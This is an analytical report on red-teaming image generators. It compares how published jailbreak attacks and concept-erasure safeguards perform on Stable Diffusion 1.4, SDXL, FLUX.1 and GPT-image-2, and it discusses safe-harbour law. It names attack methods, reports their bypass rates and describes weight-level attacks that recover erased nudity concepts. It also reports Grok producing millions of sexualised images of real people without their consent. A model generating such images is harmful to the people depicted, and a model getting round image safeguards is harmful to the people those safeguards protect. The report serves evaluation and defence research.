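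A tight budget is a reasonable excuse for running only a small test on a newer model, but a weaker excuse for not testing one at all. The excuse is stronger for attacks that need many attempts per prompt, since paid services charge for each attempt. A long run of harmful requests may also get the researcher's account suspended.

### Terms of use and criminal law

The terms of leading AI companies prohibit outside safety research, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Researchers who break these terms risk a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish people for good-faith testing. In his 2024 talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre described the proposal as a voluntary commitment by companies. He said researchers whose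 accounts had been suspended got little explanation and had no good way to appeal.

Security researchers in the United States already have some protection. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. It's less clear how that policy applies to testing whether an image service will produce gore, since this may not involve a break-in.

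HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January. Organisations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over the authorised work. HackerOne offers the framework to its customers, and it covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A researcher comparing five image services would therefore be protected on all of them only if each company had adopted this framework or a similar one.

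Researchers who run a model on their own hardware also avoid account bans, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 shares this advantage with newer open models. Terms of service don't stop all testing of commercial systems, since Sheng and colleagues, Mustafa and colleagues, and Ying and colleagues all published results on such systems in 2026.

A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal law, which is a serious obstacle to testing for child sexual abuse material. Hanson (2025), writing for the British government in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, said that without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. He proposed giving ministers the power to create a legal defence for authorised testers. The power would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent.

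The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* confirms that the Act contains the testing defence, which ministers can use to let relevant organisations hold image generators designed for abuse material to study what they can do. But a university laboratory can't start testing just because the Act has passed, since the defence needs further regulations and a minister has to authorise the testers. The law firm DWF, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), also reported that only certain provisions of the Act came into force on 29 June.

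This part of the law does little to explain why researchers test on old models, because an illegal image is illegal whether it comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or from FLUX 3. The law does limit what public benchmarks can measure, so a published success rate for "sexual content" is unlikely to include the images the law treats most severely.

### What gets published

Javier Rando, the first author of the paper on adversarial problems, made a related complaint in a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a major machine-learning conference. He wrote that papers on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse, had become "a new sort of ImageNet competition". In the ImageNet competition, teams tried to beat each other's accuracy on a fixed set of photographs. According to Rando, a typical jailbreak paper alters an attack that already works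 on some models and reports that it now works 5% more often on the same models.

Rando thinks researchers learn little from such papers about why models fail. As evidence, he points out that people measuring a model's robustness still use the original GCG attack rather than its slightly better successors. He recommends that researchers who write attack papers look for new kinds of vulnerability, either in systems claimed to be robust or in new products and types of model. Results on a system that wasn't trained to resist attacks probably won't transfer to one that was.

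Rando was writing about language models, but his argument applies fairly well to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its developers didn't train it to refuse anything, so a slightly better attack on it is the sort of result he considers uninteresting. An attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after concept erasure could still meet his standard if the erasure method's inventors had claimed it was robust. The attack would then be testing the safeguard, so the age of the underlying model would matter less.

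Some of Rando's colleagues replied that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but thought the same people could often work on something more promising. The colleagues' reply is a fairly good defence of training students on old image models, since they can learn the methods on cheap equipment, but a weaker defence of publishing every result as a finding about image generators. Others told Rando that authors are bad at judging the importance of their own papers, which suggests that reviewers as well as authors have to ask why a paper tests the model it does.

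Neither Rando's post nor the counts of image papers can show what motivates authors. The counts would look much the same whether authors were competing for higher scores or just needed a fair comparison.

In their joint paper, Rando and colleagues are more sympathetic to simple, artificial problems. They give two valid reasons for research on attacks: to find real security vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. They want researchers to state in each paper which goal they are pursuing. A demonstration on a real product can be valuable even if "harmful" has no precise definition. They argue that scientific work should focus on narrow problems where success is precisely defined.

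Rando and colleagues take their example of a well-defined problem from image recognition. Researchers asked whether an attacker could make a program misclassify a picture by changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The attacker's powers and the measure of success were clear, so everyone could compare methods. Yet Rando and colleagues report that this problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they conclude that vague methods are even less likely to solve today's harder problems. A sceptic could instead conclude that a field can work on a precise problem for ten years without making any real system safe.

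Using Stable Diffusion 1.4 fixes the model being tested, but the result is still vague if a classifier judges the images by its own criteria for violence. Lu and colleagues came closer to a fully precise test because they combined fixed weights with concepts such as churches and golf balls, which a standard classifier can recognise fairly reliably.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The strongest argument for testing on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is that people can still use it to do harm. OpenAI can quickly add a filter to its service, and it will switch off GPT-image-2 in February. Nobody can add a filter to the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on private computers or switch them off, and no company watches the prompts or suspends accounts. Someone who wants to make abusive pictures therefore has good reason to prefer such a model to a commercial service. For this kind of misuse, GPT-image-2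 could be the less relevant target, even though it is newer.

The old model's relevance depends on how many abusive images people make with it compared with later open models. Download counts are a poor measure of this because one download can supply many private copies, automated programs may fetch the same files repeatedly, and altered versions of a model have their own counts. Investigators who trace the images they find to particular models would provide better evidence. Without that evidence, the argument shows that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could matter a great deal, but not that it matters more than SDXL or FLUX. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues don't rely on this argument and instead justify using the model by its place in earlier research.

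Many published tests would have little to do with actual abuse even if most abusive images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A person who runs the model at home can simply remove the image filter, which is easier than finding a prompt that gets past it. That person also won't install a safeguard from a 2026 paper. Concept erasure protects only people who use the edited copy of the model, and the unedited copy is still available.

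The continued availability of the weights better justifies research on other questions: what the model can produce without any filter, how easily people can adapt it to new kinds of abuse, and how investigators can recognise its output. It also justifies testing safeguards for companies that still host the model, such as DeepInfra, because a host can replace its copy with an edited one and keep the filters on.

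Old open models are also useful for testing safeguards for future releases. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights wants to remove dangerous abilities first, in a way that users can't undo. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is convenient for testing whether an erasure method withstands an attacker with full access to the model. Lu and colleagues got discouraging results for several methods. A developer would still have to repeat the test on the model it intends to release.

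### When an old target is the right one

Testing on an old model is justified when the claim is about that model, or about a mechanism that researchers have shown it shares with newer models. It is easy to check whether a claim is about the old model.

The second condition requires an experiment on a newer model. Even if both models contain a similar part, such as a CLIP text encoder, other parts of the newer model may change the result. The experiment can be much smaller than the original study, as long as it tests the explanation and not just the final score.

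Zhang, Cheng and colleagues provide a partial example. In theory, their erasure method leaves the representations of other objects unchanged, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4 the classifier's accuracy on those objects fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The team attributed this mainly to the codes the model adds to mark each word's position in the prompt, which their calculation leaves out. On FLUX, they made the edit at an earlier stage, where these codes don't interfere, and the loss was 0.6 points. For UCE, which also leaves out the codes, the loss fell from 6.7 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.2 on FLUX.

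Both results fit the explanation. But the team changed both the model and the place of the edit, so FLUX may simply be easier to edit without side effects. Making the edit at both stages in both models would show which explanation is right. If the position codes are responsible, the finding from the old model also applies to newer ones, and a later study could rely on it without repeating all the work on FLUX.

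Most comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.4 don't need an experiment of this kind if they claim only that one method outperforms another on that model. The experiment becomes necessary if the abstract presents the same results as a finding about "text-to-image models".

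## Do attack results on old open models hold for deployed image services?

Sheng and colleagues came close to running the experiment needed to test such a broad claim. They applied eleven published attack methods to three open models and one commercial service under common rules. On average, the methods succeeded about 64% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and less than 2% of the time on GPT-image-2. The methods also ranked differently on the two models, so results on the older one were a poor guide to how dangerous the attacks were on GPT-image-2 and which were worst.

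### Rebuilding the attacks

The comparison was possible because Sheng and colleagues had automated the work of rebuilding old attacks. Their system, PIXJAIL, is a group of AI agents that turns a paper into a working test. One language model reads the paper and plans the code, another writes it, and a third compares the code with the paper and sends it back if they don't match. The agents build the rest of the test, including the prompts, target, filter and judge, in a similar cycle. They needed an average of two or three rounds and 13 minutes per method, and people then checked the test code by hand.

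Before comparing the attacks, Sheng and colleagues tested each rebuilt attack under its own paper's settings to see whether it reproduced the published result. The last column below gives each attack's result on the same model under the common rules.

| Method | Published rate | Rebuilt, own settings | Common rules, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% (bypass) | 100% | 53.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 54.2% | 50.0% | 59.7% |
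| DACA | 30% | 28.3% | 94.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 93.7% | 90.5% | not tested |
| JPA | 90.9% | 91.1% | not tested |
| JailFuzzer | 100% (bypass) | 100% | 50.3% |
| HTS | 81.5% (bypass) | 89.4% | 64.1% |
| DiffZOO | 59% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 92.8% | 86.7% |
| R2A | 90% | 73.9% | 92.3% |
| Low-Effort | 71.5% (four attempts) | 71.8% | 63.1% |

Sheng and colleagues report an average error of 2.1%, but that average lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, HTS came out 7.9 points too high and PGJ 7.2 points too low. Regardless of direction, the average error is 3.8 points. It is 1.4 points for the seven methods with published code and 7.9 for the four without. The rebuilt attacks are accurate enough to measure a 60-point gap between two targets, but not to rank two similar methods if either had no published code.

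### The effect of the rules and the effect of the target

The last two columns of that table show how much a result can change while the model stays the same. For the nine methods with both figures, the result moves up or down by an average of 26 points, with a median of 18. Part of this comes from the three papers that reported bypass rates, but the average is still 19 points without them, mostly because of DACA.

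With the rules held constant, the differences between targets are easier to interpret.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | GPT-image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 94.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 2.4% |
| R2A | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 3.9% |
| HTS | 64.1% | 64.1% | 75.7% | 2.7% |
| PGJ | 63.5% | 69.6% | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| DiffZOO | 63.0% | 59.1% | 66.9% | 0.0% |
| Low-Effort | 62.2% | 63.1% | 91.1% | 1.9% |
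| MMA-Diffusion | 60.3% | 59.7% | 52.7% | 0.8% |
| SneakyPrompt | 53.0% | 54.7% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| JailFuzzer | 50.3% | 55.2% | 67.4% | 1.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 49.7% | 50.3% | 60.2% | 3.1% |
| JPA | 49.7% | 50.0% | 53.0% | 3.3% |
| Mean | 63.9% | 64.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |

(The paper's text gives slightly higher means for the open models, such as 65.4% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because those averages leave out JPA and HTS.)

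Moving from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to SDXL changed a method's success rate by about 10 points on average, less than changing the test rules, such as the prompts and judge, typically did. So two papers that test different attacks on the same old model, each with its own prompts and judge, may be less comparable than two tests on different open models under the same rules. Moving to GPT-image-2 lowered the success rate by 62 points, a drop that changing the rules would not plausibly explain.

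Sheng and colleagues could choose the filter for the three open models, but GPT-image-2, in the last column, comes with OpenAI's own checks. The 62-point drop therefore measures the difference between a model with a research filter and a complete commercial service.

The model's age doesn't explain the drop either. Attacks succeeded more often on SDXL than on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Sheng and colleagues suggest that a more capable model gives attackers more to exploit. Later open models show no sign of being harder to attack. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports harmful-output rates between 64% and 86% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and between 62% and 84% for Qwen-Image, in tests with I2P and the MMA-Diffusion attack. Those tests used different rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones,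 but both models use a transformer design, unlike Stable Diffusion 1.4, and both were still easy to misuse. Results from a newer open model could therefore still be a bad guide to GPT-image-2.

### Does the ranking carry over?

Tests on an old model could still be useful if they ranked attacks in the same order as tests on the deployed service would. A company with time to defend against only three attacks would then know which three to choose, even if the measured success rates were wrong.

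Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. To calculate it, rank the n methods on each target and take the difference d between each method's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, the squared differences in rank across the eleven methods add up to 49.5, which gives a correlation of 1 − 297/1320, or 0.775. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and GPT-image-2, the sum is 216.5 and the correlation is only about 0.02. The values below include a small correction for ties.

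| Pair of targets | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL | 0.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and GPT-image-2 | 0.00 |
| SDXL and GPT-image-2 | 0.21 |

JPA tied for last place on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but came second on GPT-image-2, while PGJ fell from fourth place to a tie for last. The five attacks that were strongest on Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 1.8% on GPT-image-2, and the other six averaged 1.7%. Choosing attacks by their strength on the old model would have worked about as well as choosing them at random.

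Eleven methods are too few to show that the rankings are unrelated. With a sample this small, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The ranking on GPT-image-2 may also be mostly noise, since all the rates are below 4%. Sheng and colleagues' table doesn't give the number of prompts behind each rate, but if it was 200, an attack that succeeded 8 times would have a rate of 4% and one that succeeded twice would have a rate of 1%. Two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much about one time in ten by chance. The evidence supports only the conclusion that nobody has shown the ranking on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to predict the ranking on a current service.

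### What a rate below 4% leaves open

None of these eleven attacks was designed for GPT-image-2. Most of the papers are older than the service, and Sheng and colleagues kept each paper's attack settings when they changed the target. The low rates therefore show that old attacks work badly on a new service, but they don't show that the service is hard to attack. Attacks designed for current services can do better. In June 2026, The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) relayed a BBC report that researchers had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent images.

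A low rate for one attempt can also become a high rate for a persistent user. R2A, the most successful method on GPT-image-2, had a rate of 3.9%. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.039)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.55

If each attempt has an independent 3.9% chance of success, a user who tries 20 times succeeds more often than not. But if the attack always works on 3.9% of the prompts and never on the rest, 20 attempts per prompt still give 3.9%. The true figure is probably between the two. A service may also suspend the account before the twentieth attempt.

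SneakyPrompt, DiffZOO and PGJ never succeeded on GPT-image-2, but their true success rates may not be zero. If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance of seeing no successes in N independent attempts is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/N, known as the rule of three. After 100 attempts with no successes, the true rate could still be 3%, about the rate that Ring-A-Bell and JPA achieved. It takes about 3,000 such failures to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Even that rate could matter for a service with millions of users, because a small share of their requests is still a lot of images.

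The comparison also lacks a row for the original harmful requests sent without any attack, so readers can't tell whether the attacks raised the success rate on GPT-image-2 at all. In September, 1.64% of OpenAI's own test prompts led to an unsafe image from this service, close to the 1.7% average for the eleven attacks. The prompts and grading were different, so the match may be a coincidence. But it's quite possible that the old attacks do no better on this service than a carefully chosen list of harmful requests.

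### Which safeguard stopped the attack?

An attack on GPT-image-2 can fail at several points. A classifier may refuse the request before generation starts. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, may block the text or an uploaded picture before it reaches the image generator. The generator may produce something harmless, or the reasoning model may block the finished image. Each of these outcomes counts as a failure in the attack success rate.

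According to the September system card, Images 2.5 now uses language models to do the initial check on requests and runs another check on an uploaded picture together with the text to catch malicious edits. A benchmark of only written prompts never triggers the second check, so it can't show whether that check works.

OpenAI can examine the layers separately because it can let the service generate an image and then ask what each check would have done. In the April test, OpenAI did this for 685 images that violated its policies. From the published totals, they divide as follows:

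| Which check would have caught the image | Images |
|---|---|
| Both the prompt check and the image check | 469 |
| Only the image check | 129 |
| Only the prompt check | 60 |
| Neither | 27 |

The two checks overlap so much that it's hard to say how much protection each one provides. The prompt check would have caught 529 of the 685 images, or 77.2%. Because it runs first, an outside observer who could see where each request stopped would conclude that it blocked most of the images. But without it, the image check would still have caught all but 60 of those 529, while removing the image check would have let through another 129 images.

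Two checks help most if they fail on different images. Here the image check missed 12.7% and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If the misses were unrelated, both checks would have failed on about 20 images, but both failed on 27. Some requests are apparently hard for both. Multiplying the two failure rates would therefore make this service look slightly safer than it was.

A safeguard's score also depends on which images reach it. The two checks together caught 96.1% of the violating images in the ordinary mode, but 87.5% in thinking mode, where the model turns many harmful requests into safe pictures. The model produced far fewer violations in thinking mode, and those that remained may have been harder to spot, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the checks had become worse.

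The subject of the prompt also affects the results. In the September test of Images 2.0, OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the sexual prompts, while 81.6% of the prompts about violence and gore led to an image that OpenAI considered safe. When an attack fails on a sexual prompt, a filter probably blocked it, but a failed attack on a violent prompt more likely produced an image that OpenAI allows. A judge with stricter rules about violence would count some of those images as successful attacks.

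Outsiders can't see where each request stopped, so the drop from 63.9% to 1.7% doesn't show that OpenAI's image filter is better than the one supplied with Stable Diffusion, or that GPT-image-2 itself is a safer model.

### Failures that the old benchmarks would not have tested

The main image-safety scandal of 2026 didn't depend on sophisticated attacks. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

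Two organisations estimated how many of these images were sexualised. The New York Times used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images and another to identify the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65% were sexualised, or just over three million. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could move that estimate by about a fifth either way.

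The usual tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 wouldn't have covered this. They check whether a written request produces a picture containing something like nudity or gore. On X, the harm came from combining a request with a photograph of a real person who hadn't agreed to it. Most image filters would allow a picture of a woman in a bikini, and a judge can't determine from the picture alone whether she consented. An attack success rate also doesn't reflect the fact that Grok published the results where the victim and everyone else could see them.

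The safeguards varied within the same service. X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January and later said Grok's public account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions didn't extend to Grok's app or website. When reporters tested the new limits, the public account was producing fewer sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts about people who hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, according to the security company Malwarebytes. The drop from 82% to 67% is small enough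 to be chance.

Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. Deployed image services therefore differ as targets, and results on one current service may not hold for another. The low rates for GPT-image-2, for example, are very weak evidence about Grok.

In November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over the images. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and were slow to act when people openly traded ways around the remaining limits. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", takes action against accounts and has sued users. No court has settled these claims. But if Virginia is right, Grok's safety depended mostly on what its owner chose to allow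 and how quickly it fixed known problems, and a test on fixed weights can't measure either.

Tests on election images found a different kind of failure. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reports in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced images supporting false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases. In OpenAI's own September test, the main Images 2.5 model had produced unsafe images for only 0.35% of political prompts, and its other version for 0.71%.

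Both results could be right. OpenAI tested whether images violated its policies, and it classed the images from about 90% of its political prompts as safe. NewsGuard tested whether the service would illustrate a false claim. A realistic picture of a candidate doing something embarrassing might pass OpenAI's test but fail NewsGuard's. The two organisations also used different prompts, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from their different definitions of harm.

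Google's Nano Banana Pro did even worse in a NewsGuard test, producing images for all 30 false claims on the first attempt. By the rule of three, a model with no refusals in 30 attempts could still refuse up to about 10% of such requests. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false claims about European leaders. Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't write a legible headline, so it would probably have passed that test.

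Deployed image services don't necessarily become safer over time. For *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated their spring tests of six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. Repeating the same test on live services can show whether they have become more or less safe.

OpenAI also now turns some election images into cartoons so that people are less likely to mistake them for evidence, according to *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026). This safeguard doesn't fit the usual measures. Because the service doesn't block the request, the safeguard would count as a failure by bypass rate, and also by a judge that checks only whether the picture shows the requested scene. It might count as a success if the judge checked whether the picture could fool a voter.

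Journalists and campaigners chose most of these cases because they expected to find a problem, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary use of a service leads to harm. The cases do show that serious failures happened in areas the old tests leave out. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can therefore overstate the risk that a known attack will get explicit images out of a well-protected service, and they don't measure the risk of edited photographs or convincing political fakes. Testing a newer model would correct the overstatement only if the test covered the whole service, and it would still miss those other risks if the prompts stayed the same.

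## Do safeguards developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 work on newer models?

A prompt filter can screen prompts for any image generator, but concept erasure usually alters the generator itself. Researchers therefore have to rewrite methods designed for the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 before using them on the transformers in FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3. They have done so for several, with mixed results. On FLUX.1, two of the best-known methods remove a named person or a cartoon character almost completely but leave most of the nudity.

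### What the methods change

UCE edits a model with a single calculation. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has cross-attention layers, where each part of the image takes in information from the words of the prompt. In these layers, the model multiplies each word's encoding c by a matrix W. UCE replaces the original matrix W<sub>0</sub> with the matrix W that minimises

‖W c<sub>erase</sub> − W<sub>0</sub> c<sub>safe</sub>‖² + the sum over kept concepts of ‖W c<sub>keep</sub> − W<sub>0</sub> c<sub>keep</sub>‖²

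The first term makes the model respond to "nudity" the way it originally responded to a safe phrase such as "fully dressed". The second term keeps its responses to other concepts the same. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes seconds.

FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers. Its transformer processes words and image patches together, and the input to each block depends on the blocks before it, so there is no fixed word encoding inside the transformer to put into the formula. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) followed a suggestion from UCE's developers and edited the layers through which the text enters the transformer. They couldn't do the same on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it combines its CLIP and T5 encodings before those layers.

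ESD retrains the model instead. An unedited copy supplies the training target:

target = prediction without prompt − γ × (prediction with "nudity" − prediction without prompt)

ESD's training formula resembles the guidance formula for ordinary image generation with the sign reversed, so after training, a request for nudity steers the image away from nudity. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues left ESD out of their FLUX tests because FLUX.1 uses flow matching, in which the model predicts a velocity for the image instead of noise. But Grebe and colleagues put velocities into ESD's formula, and the method ran.

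ESD's central idea carries over to FLUX.1, but the choice of what to retrain does not. To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD normally retrains the whole U-Net except the cross-attention layers. On FLUX.1, Grebe and colleagues trained an add-on of about 7.5 million parameters to some of the attention layers of the 12-billion-parameter model. A weak result for ESD on FLUX.1 could come from the model's new design, the choice of layers or the training settings.

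### The same prompts on two designs

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, tested UCE and ESD on both models. They generated images from the 931 I2P prompts labelled as sexual, then counted exposed body parts with the NudeNet detector.

| Method | Detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Detections on FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 197 | 275 |
| UCE | 83 | 245 |

Both methods appear to work worse on FLUX.1, and UCE much worse. But the paper gives no counts for the unedited models on these prompts, so we can't tell how much each method reduced detections. For example, 275 detections after editing would be a drop of about two thirds if the unedited model had 800, but almost no change if it had 300.

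The GEM paper, from the same research group, supplies part of the missing information. Its figures count images with at least one detection, so they can't be combined with those in the table, where one image can count several times. Unedited FLUX.1 produced unsafe images for 20.2% of the 931 prompts (about 188 images), compared with 17.6% after ESD (about 164) and 18.7% after UCE (about 174). ESD therefore removed roughly one unsafe image in eight, and UCE one in thirteen.

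*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives before-and-after figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a different set of prompts, from the Ring-A-Bell attack. Grebe and colleagues also used Ring-A-Bell prompts, so this set allows a rough comparison of how much each method achieved on each design.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after | Reduction | FLUX.1, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
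| ESD | 83.1% → 69.7% | 16% | 63.9% → 62.1% | 3% |
| UCE | 83.1% → 33.1% | 60% | 63.9% → 55.4% | 13% |

The two teams chose their own prompts, settings and scoring, so small differences between their results mean little. UCE's reduction is far larger on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which supports the impression from the detection counts that it is much less effective on FLUX.1. ESD was already weak on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with these prompts, so its poor result on FLUX.1 is less surprising and may not be mainly due to the new architecture.

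On FLUX.1, ESD did better with the MMA-Diffusion prompts, roughly halving the share of unsafe images from 27.4% to 14.0%. A claim that ESD "fails on FLUX" should therefore also name the prompts used.

The words researchers erase also affect the result. Grebe and colleagues erased "nudity" in their main test and "nudity naked erotic sexual" in another, using the same model, prompts and detector. With the longer phrase, the share of I2P prompts that led to an unsafe image fell from 18.7% to 14.7% for UCE but rose from 17.6% to 19.7% for ESD, so UCE went from doing worse than ESD to doing better. Braun and colleagues also erased these four words, which may be why UCE does better than ESD on FLUX.1 in their counts.

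### Methods that succeed on several models

On FLUX.1, some methods do much better than UCE and ESD. Grebe and colleagues compared six methods, including their own, GEM. The table shows the share of unsafe images after each method erased "nudity". The last column covers 100 images generated from plain requests such as "a photo of a naked person".

| Method | I2P | *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (pornography) | Plain requests |
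|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 51.6% | 77% |
| UCE | 18.7% | 49.3% | 73% |
| EraseAnything | 17.7% | 45.2% | 42% |
| ESD | 17.6% | 46.9% | 56% |
| Concept Ablation | 12.4% | 32.8% | 53% |
| EraseFlow | 9.8% | 36.7% | 42% |
| GEM | 6.8% | 19.6% | 10% |

The model a method was designed for doesn't reliably predict how well it works on newer ones. Concept Ablation was written for U-Net models, and Grebe and colleagues adapted it to FLUX.1 with the same layers and settings as ESD. It did better on I2P and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* than EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. EraseAnything did better on the plain requests and the MMA-Diffusion prompts. The I2P results for ESD, EraseAnything and UCE are too close to rank, because EraseFlow's I2P rate varied by nearly a percentage point when Grebe and colleagues repeated its training.

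GEM worked on two models, but with a lot of retuning. Grebe and colleagues also used it to remove the cartoon character Stitch from FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The setting for how hard training pushes the model away from the unwanted concept was 2 on FLUX.1 and 0.2 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. They also raised the number of training steps from 100 to 500 and cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, by a factor of ten.

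Without such changes, a safeguard like EraseFlow could damage the model it is applied to. Grebe and colleagues ran EraseFlow for 100 rounds to remove Stitch from FLUX.1. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Stitch was still recognisable in about 77% of images after 14 rounds and in none after 15. By then the model had also lost most of its ability to draw other characters, and it produced a recognisable Snoopy only 13% of the time, down from 99%. Running all 100 rounds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 would have continued far past the point where this damage began.

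Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also changed their method for FLUX by moving the edit to an earlier stage. Such changes are legitimate, but when researchers retune a method for each model, success shows that the idea works on both designs, not that the published settings for Stable Diffusion 1.4 would give a developer the same protection on a new model. A study could test both claims by running each method on the new model once with its old settings and once after tuning on separate prompts. In the GEM paper, the tests of different settings use the same prompt sets as the main results, so the reported rates may be somewhat better than a developer would get on new prompts.

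Comparisons on newer models leave out safeguards that the researchers couldn't run on them. Grebe and colleagues excluded Receler and STEREO because the methods or their existing code didn't work on FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5. STEREO was one of the strongest methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in tests by Lu and colleagues, so the comparison by Grebe and colleagues doesn't show how one of the best older safeguards would perform on FLUX.1.

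An erasure method written for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not work even on version 2.1. Both versions use a U-Net, but 2.1 has a different text encoder, and its developers filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. Braun and colleagues tested six erasure methods on version 1.4, and three of them were incompatible with 2.1 or didn't function on it. RECE did run on 2.1, but they raised the number of erasure rounds from three to five when removing celebrities.

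The AEGIS paper lists Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 as base models, but 1.4 is the default, and the main comparison of eleven methods for erasing nudity uses it. AEGIS did best in that comparison, with an attack success rate of 3.5% on the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Success on 2.1 is evidence that such a method tolerates a new text encoder and different training data. It is weak evidence that the method would work on FLUX.1, because AEGIS retrains the U-Net and FLUX.1 uses a transformer instead. A low attack success rate on 2.1 also has to be compared with the unedited model's rate, since 2.1's filtered training data may be part of the reason it is low.

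### When the test is weaker than the safeguard

A safeguard can look strong on a new model because researchers tested it with old attacks. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried attacks written for Stable Diffusion on copies of FLUX.1 from which concepts had been erased. The attacks brought back very little of the erased content.

Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this to the text encoder. They looked for the words closest to the concept of nudity in each encoder's vocabulary. In CLIP, these included "nude", "naked" and "topless". In T5, they were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline". T5's encoding of a word depends heavily on the rest of the sentence, so wording tuned to CLIP does not have the same effect on T5.

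Grebe and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On unedited FLUX.1, the Ring-A-Bell attack prompts produced unsafe images 63.9% of the time, less often than plain requests for nudity, which did so 77% of the time.

When Jiang and colleagues designed an attack specifically for FLUX.1, they recovered the erased concepts. The attack retrains a small part of the model, so it requires access to the weights, which users of a hosted service don't have. Its success suggests that the concepts were still in the model. They conclude that existing erasure methods on FLUX.1 all worked by weakening the link between the concept's words and the image. Lu and colleagues found that several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also mostly hid concepts rather than removing them.

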